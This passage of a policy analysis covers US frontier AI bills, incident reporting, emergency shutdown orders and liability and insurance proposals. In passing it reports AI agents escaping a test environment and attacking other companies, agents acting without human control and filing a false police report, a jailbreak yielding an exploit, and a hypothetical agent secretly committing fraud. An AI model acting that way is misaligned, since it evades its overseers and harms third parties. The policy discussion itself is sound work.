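- access to a model's weights without permission, or their theft or alteration, if someone dies or is injured
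- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The same argument would apply to the RubyGems incident.

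The companies may have reported some of these incidents anyway. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, and California won't publish anonymized annual summaries until 2027. The public learned of the incidents from company announcements and independent researchers. SB 53 therefore can't be credited with exposing the failures, and its definition gave companies a good excuse not to report them.

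The failures influenced Congress. On 23 July, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which she was helping to introduce, treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. Developers would have 72 hours to report one. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent that strayed during a test and then stopped had never been out of control.

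### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft with four colleagues on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also covered subjects far from frontier safety, such as content moderation and layoffs caused by AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any subject.

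The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) puts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Over 50 million dollars in revenue and at least 1 billion spent on AI in three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use |
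| Very large | Over 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion spent on AI in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the precautions are good enough |

Each of the upper tiers requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent 20 billion dollars on a powerful model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, even if its own staff used the model every day.

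The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better training produced dangerous models below the computing limit, as *Certified Safe* had warned, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

Large developers must register before they may develop or operate a frontier model. Registering only requires them to file a statement about their owners and contacts and pay a fee, so it is far from approval. Each violation of the reporting and audit rules would cost up to a million dollars for every day it continued.

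### Who would judge the largest developers

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. For very large developers, a second reviewer, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, assesses whether the framework and other precautions are adequate. This reviewer would be a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the developer would choose and hire it.

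The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This is closer to the FDA's test for drugs than to *Certified Safe*, which left benefits out. It is also harder to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will help start an epidemic. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

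A verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any weakness, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that explanation. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

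The July text requires none of this before a release. OpenAI put two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT within a month, and both could have launched between one verifier's report and the next. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment after a major change, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for it. The text thus relies on regular inspection of the company rather than approval of each product before release.

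Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends private verifiers as a way to attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts, and to update technical methods without a new law each time. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argued that fixed rules would not work for a technology that changes so fast.

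This arrangement is weak because developers pay the verifiers that judge them and can switch to another. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and by revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the developer ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was merely careless would not owe victims damages.

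The verifiers would also take time to appear. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year to engage a verifier after the first available one was licensed. Even if that happened as soon as the rules were ready, about 18 months could pass between the law's enactment and the first engagement.

### An emergency order, day by day

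The July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and would cover training and internal use as well as public release. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger were too urgent, provided the Secretary explained why in writing.

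Suppose the Secretary orders a developer to switch off a model at once, and the developer uses all the time it has to respond.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for deciding after the hearing |
| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

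At the hearing, the Secretary has to present the evidence and prove it is adequate. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order is issued, a developer can go to court only to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional.

That delay matters because the controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days in June. A developer in Anthropic's position would again have its model back, or have made a deal, before any judge could examine the reasons for the order. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days, but the Secretary would be reviewing their own decision.

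In other respects the developer would be much better off. The order would have to describe the danger, any correction that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Congress would receive a copy within three days. These rules address most of what the four House members asked Lutnick after the June order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

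It is less clear whether the Amazon jailbreak would have justified an order. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model gives help with a weapon that "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed to the weaker models that found the same flaws. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, and the government could have cited that wording to argue that other companies' models don't count. Anthropic's better defence would have been the scale of harm, since some software flaws and one working exploit fall far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

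The bill would make this procedure the only one that any federal official, including the president, could use to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export law for that purpose. A future Secretary might get around this by claiming to act only out of concern about foreign military intelligence, the subject of the rule that Lutnick's letter relied on.

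### The fight over state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its effect on the states (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

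The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. The narrower version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply laws that don't single out AI developers. Ordinary negligence lawsuits should therefore remain possible, but the bill gives victims no new right to compensation from developers.

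That satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. It called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the remaining limits on states and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Under the July text, members of the public could report a safety incident, and an employee presumably could too, but it would be harder to expose a company that quietly ignored its own framework if no incident occurred.

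The sponsors answered the first objection by saying that developers need one national standard instead of 50. Their bill was also stricter than SB 53 on audits and deadlines, and it let state attorneys general sue developers under the federal rules. But states would no longer have been able to set stricter rules of their own, so if the Under Secretary wrote weak rules for safety frameworks, California could only enforce them.

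Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, responded to the complaint that regulation would burden small companies by saying that the bill concerned only a handful of developers. His colleague Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, admitted that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the two proposals that joined it in early December don't override them either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this change remarkable.

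### Approval, inspectors and a limit on speed

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since published a draft. Both bills, like Trahan's, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who tests a model and what must happen before its release.

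| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What release requires | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Tests, and compliance with government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
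| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

The MONITOR Act would create a full pre-market approval system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. Developers who were refused approval would have a formal decision to dispute, which OpenAI did not have in June, but release without approval would be illegal. Courts might limit this licensing requirement on free speech grounds.

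Schiff argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, who would assess risks and report them (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give that role to government staff, who would test a model before the company's own employees could use it and again before its public release. The failures of 2026 happened during tests and internal work, so an inspector who first saw a model at its launch would have been too late to catch them. Government evaluators would also not depend on developers for business. But the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more, and staff who work beside a developer's engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do.

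The draft's liability rule also fits those failures, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face and RubyGems had not agreed to take part in any test, and under a rule like this they could seek compensation from OpenAI without relying only on older state law. The EU's product liability rules would not compensate a business in their position.

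The draft goes furthest on the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what goes into building a model, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban AI research that runs entirely without people. No other proposal described here would let an official slow down a company whose current model is safe on the grounds that its next model might be unsafe.

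Such a limit needs a measure of capability that developers can't easily manipulate, and AISI's experience with outdated tests suggests this will be hard to develop. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would gather information first. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing that work.

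Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a less strict bill, could have taken about as long to put its verifiers to work.

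### A switch for models that go wrong

The sole aim of the AI Kill Switch Act is to guarantee a way to shut down advanced models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, presented it as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 order. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by Lieu's office, they complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. They also cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a shutdown requirement.

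SB 1047 had contained the same idea. Shutting down a model on a company's own servers is fairly easy technically, since Anthropic turned off two models in one evening. Stopping an agent that had copied files to other people's computers would be harder, and recalling published weights would be impossible. A switch also leaves open who decides to use it and on what evidence. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure tries to settle those questions, so the two bills would work better together than either would alone.

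Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic has also written a bill. A spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026).

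Safety advocates criticised the draft after Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, and that passing it could reduce the pressure for a stronger law to nothing. This criticism is stronger because Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act would also have taken some existing powers away from officials, but it would have given them a specific emergency power in exchange.

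In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would give courts a standard for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote that John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a bill but were a long way from a deal.

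### Where the bills stand

The House referred the July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and the bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none of those had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September either (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

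Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about her revised version. The MONITOR Act is only days old, and the SAFE AI Act remains a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party but has not become law either.

The White House has moved ahead on one part of these proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, which it announced in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of the bills would require verifiers nearly that soon, but a future administration could drop the demand more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

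The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and sponsors who want to pursue them will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Some Democrats had feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of this Congress to push through a bill of their own. Democrats will control the next Congress, but any law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

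## Proposals that rely mainly on liability

While Congress considers these bills, Americans harmed by an AI model have to rely mainly on tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. Tort law already applies to AI developers, and some scholars would rather strengthen it than create a licensing system.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law Center, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is $100 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. A regulator would have to choose between these estimates before deciding whether to require a precaution that cost $10 million. A court only has to measure the harm that has already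 happened and award damages based on its size.

Weil also points out that a company has little reason to make its product safer once it has approval, but the prospect of being sued gives it a reason for as long as people use the product. Liability also lets the company choose its own precautions, which matters if it knows more than officials do, as Shavell argued. Damages also help people who never used the model and so cannot punish its maker by switching to a competitor.

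But damages may not restrain an over-optimistic developer, as Guerreiro and colleagues found. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), warns that the developers who most underestimate the danger may be the quickest to release their models. For this and other reasons, it recommends using tort law to support regulation, not replace it. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that regulation should instead support tort law.

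### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Companies have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, but their duty to prevent financial loss or distress is much narrower. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer might have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

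To prove breach, the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Under current law, deciding not to build the model doesn't count as one. Weil compares this to a case in which a driver hits a pedestrian, where the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask whether a developer used established safety methods, without considering whether it should have built such a capable model.

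Following common practice may not be enough to avoid liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk.

Causation is hard to prove when a user commits a crime with the model. Courts increasingly excuse a company only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI developers may struggle to show this because they publish warnings about misuse themselves. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, so states may also differ on AI. The claimant also has to show that the model made a difference. For example, someone harmed by an attacker who used the Amazon jailbreak might lose if a weaker model would have helped the attacker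 just as much.

Tort law normally requires an injury or a loss of property, so it offers little help with wider harms such as interference in an election.

### Two shootings and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, relatives and the province are suing OpenAI in American federal courts. The victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company argued that it had no duty to alert the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

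OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that some safeguards worked, but they could also help the claimants, who can ask why so many refusals did not lead the company to do more.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, telling a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow suing over the attack replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI's request for dismissal still appears to be pending. If the free speech defence succeeded, it could block many claims based on what a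 chatbot wrote.

Neither dispute has reached a trial, and an earlier case shows why a clear precedent may take years. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases. The settlements spared the families a long fight but did not establish what reasonable care requires of other developers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that more families have since sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

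Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which nobody intended the harm. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped it. Under the bill, the victims could recover damages from the developer by showing that the agent's conduct would have been a legal wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it.

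The bill would not help the victims of a shooting, because the user intended the crime. Ramakrishnan proposes a smaller change that could help in more cases. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child's suicide, a jury could infer without further evidence that its developer was careless.

### Where the evidence comes from

Victims rarely know how a developer tested its model or what its staff noticed. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the developer's published safety framework promised to monitor for such attacks, the hospital could show that the company broke its promise. A report of a similar incident a month earlier would help show that the attack was foreseeable, and the criminals' conversations with the model would show how much it helped them.

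Disclosure laws create some of these records and also help define reasonable care. Courts often treat violating a safety law as strong evidence of negligence. Voluntary standards can have a similar effect. Kierans and colleagues argue that the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology may already have legal weight for this reason.

But a record is of little use to a victim deciding whether to sue if the victim can't find it. Incident reports under California's SB 53, for example, are confidential. Once a case is under way, the court can order the company to hand over relevant documents, but this is expensive. Days before OpenAI asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to be dismissed, a judge refused to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT entirely secret and allowed only narrow redactions.

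Liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers, because written findings may help a future claimant. Fines created the same incentive in Figueroa and colleagues' economic model. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for tort claims against developers, but he calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because of this incentive. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks.

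A legislature could also make ignorance a weaker defence by requiring companies to keep records of their investigations, or by telling courts to count a thorough investigation as evidence of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Weil accepts this. If an AI system killed a million people, he wrote in Noema, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. After human extinction, there would be nobody to sue. Making several companies jointly liable would help only a little; Weil thinks it would increase the available money less than tenfold.

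*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Developers would pay punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation.

Suppose a developer contains its agents badly, creating a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost 10 trillion dollars. The expected harm is 100 million dollars, but the developer could never pay for the catastrophe. The poor containment also creates a 10 percent chance that an agent will escape and do 20 million dollars of damage to another company. If the developer would have to pay only compensation for this smaller accident, its expected cost is 2 million dollars. If a court would add a billion dollars in punitive damages, the expected cost rises to 102 million dollars, equal to the total expected harm from both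 risks.

The developer would then be willing to spend up to 102 million dollars to remove both risks, instead of 2 million. If the smaller accident happened anyway, the developer would pay the award, and the injured company would normally receive all of it.

A developer might respond by preventing only the smaller accidents. If an agent escaped through a website, for instance, the developer could block that website and change nothing else about the agent's containment. Weil would therefore base the punitive damages on how much the precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the best precaution against small escapes did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the court would add no punitive damages.

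Events in 2026 suggest that smaller accidents may be common enough for this approach to work. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), companies were reportedly investigating thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control. The groups allege that one agent gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and that another gave a false report to the Philadelphia police. They are asking the court to order the companies to change their behavior, not to award damages. Under Weil's proposal, a victim of such an accident could claim far more than its own loss.

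Current law would not allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that did not happen. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute could not override a constitutional limit.

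The proposal also requires the court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has seen, which brings back the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid. In the example, the right punitive award would be 100 million dollars if the chance were 1 in a million, and 10 billion dollars if it were 1 in 10,000. Juries would have no reliable way to choose between such estimates, and developers could not predict what they would owe.

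In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that his approach would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare. If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the award in the example would have to be a trillion dollars. No developer could pay that, so the original problem would return.

### Insurance with the state behind it

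Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy insurance, limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of government money in addition to the insurance. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a common fund. After an accident too large for one operator's insurance, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to the fund, up to a fixed limit. If the damages exceed the fund, Congress decides what further help to give.

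Suppose five AI developers had to join a similar system. Each buys 2 billion dollars of private insurance and promises up to 4 billion for a common fund. The government pays for any damage beyond what the insurance and the fund cover. The table shows, in billions of dollars, who would pay if one of them caused an accident.

| Harm | Insurer of the developer at fault | All five developers through the fund | Government |
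|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 78 |

The insurance premium would encourage care before any accident. If an insurer thought a model had a 5 percent chance each year of causing at least 2 billion dollars of harm, it would charge at least 100 million a year. If good test results convinced it that the developer's safeguards had reduced the chance to 1 percent, it could charge as little as 20 million, saving the developer up to 80 million a year. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that premiums could influence companies more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit. The common fund would also give each developer a reason to worry about careless competitors.

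Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would need a policy before training, based on what it expected the model to do, and another before deployment, based on what tests showed. If no insurer offered a policy the developer could afford, the project could not go ahead. This would restrain a developer that underestimated the risk, because the insurer would make its own estimate.

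In effect, the insurer would decide whether to approve the model, and to do so it would need the risk estimate that Weil thinks regulators cannot agree on. Insurers price fire cover for houses using records of many past fires, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers might refuse to cover such uncertain risks, and that some researchers doubt that insurers monitor their customers closely. If every insurer refused, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. The government could prevent this by covering the largest losses, but taxpayers would bear much of the risk.

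The limit on liability also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. In the example, the developer at fault and its competitors each pay 4 billion dollars into the fund, whether the harm is 22 billion or 100 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that the limit on nuclear liability helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to reduce the harm an accident could do.

Nuclear power is also an awkward model for a system based mainly on liability. An American reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors can order it to shut down, so insurance was never the only protection against a disaster. The nuclear fund can also spread the cost across more than 90 reactors, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

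### Certification in exchange for a safe harbour

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom and the Mercatus Center, instead proposes that developers could earn protection from some lawsuits by meeting a private safety standard.

Ball objects mainly to holding developers liable for what their users do. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he thinks AI will become an equally basic technology. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but a system with general intelligence could foreseeably contribute to almost any harm. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He thinks that if Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit,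 however small its part in the harm.

The comparison with telephones is weaker for a model that refuses some requests and helps with others. Its developer can train it to refuse help with a particular weapon, but a telephone company does not choose which crimes its lines can be used for.

In Ball's system, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would get a safe harbour from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models, including harm caused by an agent that escaped during a test.

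If OpenAI had been certified before the two shootings, the negligence claims would probably fail unless the claimants could prove one of those exceptions. Hugging Face could still sue over the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test. Developers would presumably pay for their audits, since Ball expects the private bodies to compete on cost. But victims of misuse would bear their own losses whenever the criminal could not pay. Ball suggests that a legislature could limit this by ending the protection above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, the law could instead presume that the developer had taken reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

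The system encourages care because a developer that fails an audit can lose its protection. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, Ball would let the commission revoke a private auditor's licence for negligence, which would remove the protection from every company it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. But if most of the industry used the same auditor, the commission might hesitate to expose all of those companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure, and the companies might count on that hesitation.

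Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that protection of this kind gives developers less reason to exceed the standard. Safety practices may then stop improving while models become more dangerous.

Participation also depends on how much developers fear being sued. A developer that expected to pay 40 million dollars a year in damages for misuse would join if certification cost it 25 million. If courts then dismissed cases like the Florida one and the developer's expected damages fell to 5 million, it would save money by leaving. If OpenAI's arguments in court succeed, they would therefore make a system like Ball's less attractive to developers.

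The July version of the FRONTIER Act changed this bargain by making very large developers hire a licensed verifier and giving them no safe harbour in return. Compulsory verification works even if courts reject most claims over misuse, and it leaves victims free to sue. If a verifier had warned about a weak safeguard and the developer had ignored the warning, the verifier's report would be strong evidence of breach, provided that the victim could obtain it. A favourable report would help the developer show reasonable care, but the jury could still disagree.

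## What review and liability cost innovation

Verification, licences and lawsuits can all make a developer more careful, but they also take time and money, and part of that burden falls on people who would have used its products. Suppose a start-up builds a model that helps doctors write prescriptions. A regulator takes three months to review it (delay), and the tests cost 5 million dollars (compliance spending). Nobody can say in advance what result would pass, so investors put in less money (uncertainty), and the company drops its plan for a more ambitious model (a product never attempted). A rival with a hundred times the revenue can afford the same 5 million (protection of large firms). To be sure of passing, the start-up also makes its model refuse questions about unusual doses, which some patients need (an over-cautious safeguard).

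Economists have measured several ways that review and liability hinder innovation in drugs and medical devices, which American officials have reviewed for decades. Regulation of frontier AI is too new for comparable studies, so much of the argument about how much it hinders innovation relies on evidence from medicine.

### New drugs before and after 1962

The number of new drugs fell sharply after Congress began in 1962 to require proof that a new drug works. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many would have appeared without the law. His model, fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, related the yearly number of drugs with a new active compound to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 such drugs a year after 1962, roughly the same as before. Companies introduced about 16 a year,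 and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

The fall in new drugs would have done little harm if the missing drugs were useless. In that case, doctors before 1962 would have prescribed many new drugs eagerly, then given them up after learning that they didn't work. Peltzman found little sign of this in the sales figures.

According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 to $400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. These figures leave out any injuries the law prevented. Peltzman also tried to estimate those, but Seidman considers that work highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters like thalidomide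 would have happened without the law.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list possible causes besides the law. Researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries, better science was making safety tests more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economists used Britain as a comparison because it had a similar drug industry but lighter regulation.

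Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one without the American law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. In a fuller statistical analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied this cost by 2.3, using assumptions that would, if anything, make the estimate too low. The law therefore probably reduced innovation a great deal, though Peltzman was wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

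Review is hardest to justify when it produces little new knowledge. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) studies generic drugs, whose effects doctors already know from years of using the original. In 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve a generic. After the agency and Congress made competition a priority in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Drug prices had risen 3.7 percent relative to other prices over the previous two years, and they fell 1.5 percent over the next two. Changes in public health insurance may explain part of that fall. Mulligan accepts that cheaper generics make it less profitable to invent drugs, but estimates that patients gained more than they lost. A full review of every small update to a familiar AI model could waste time in the same way.

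### Medical devices under stricter and lighter rules

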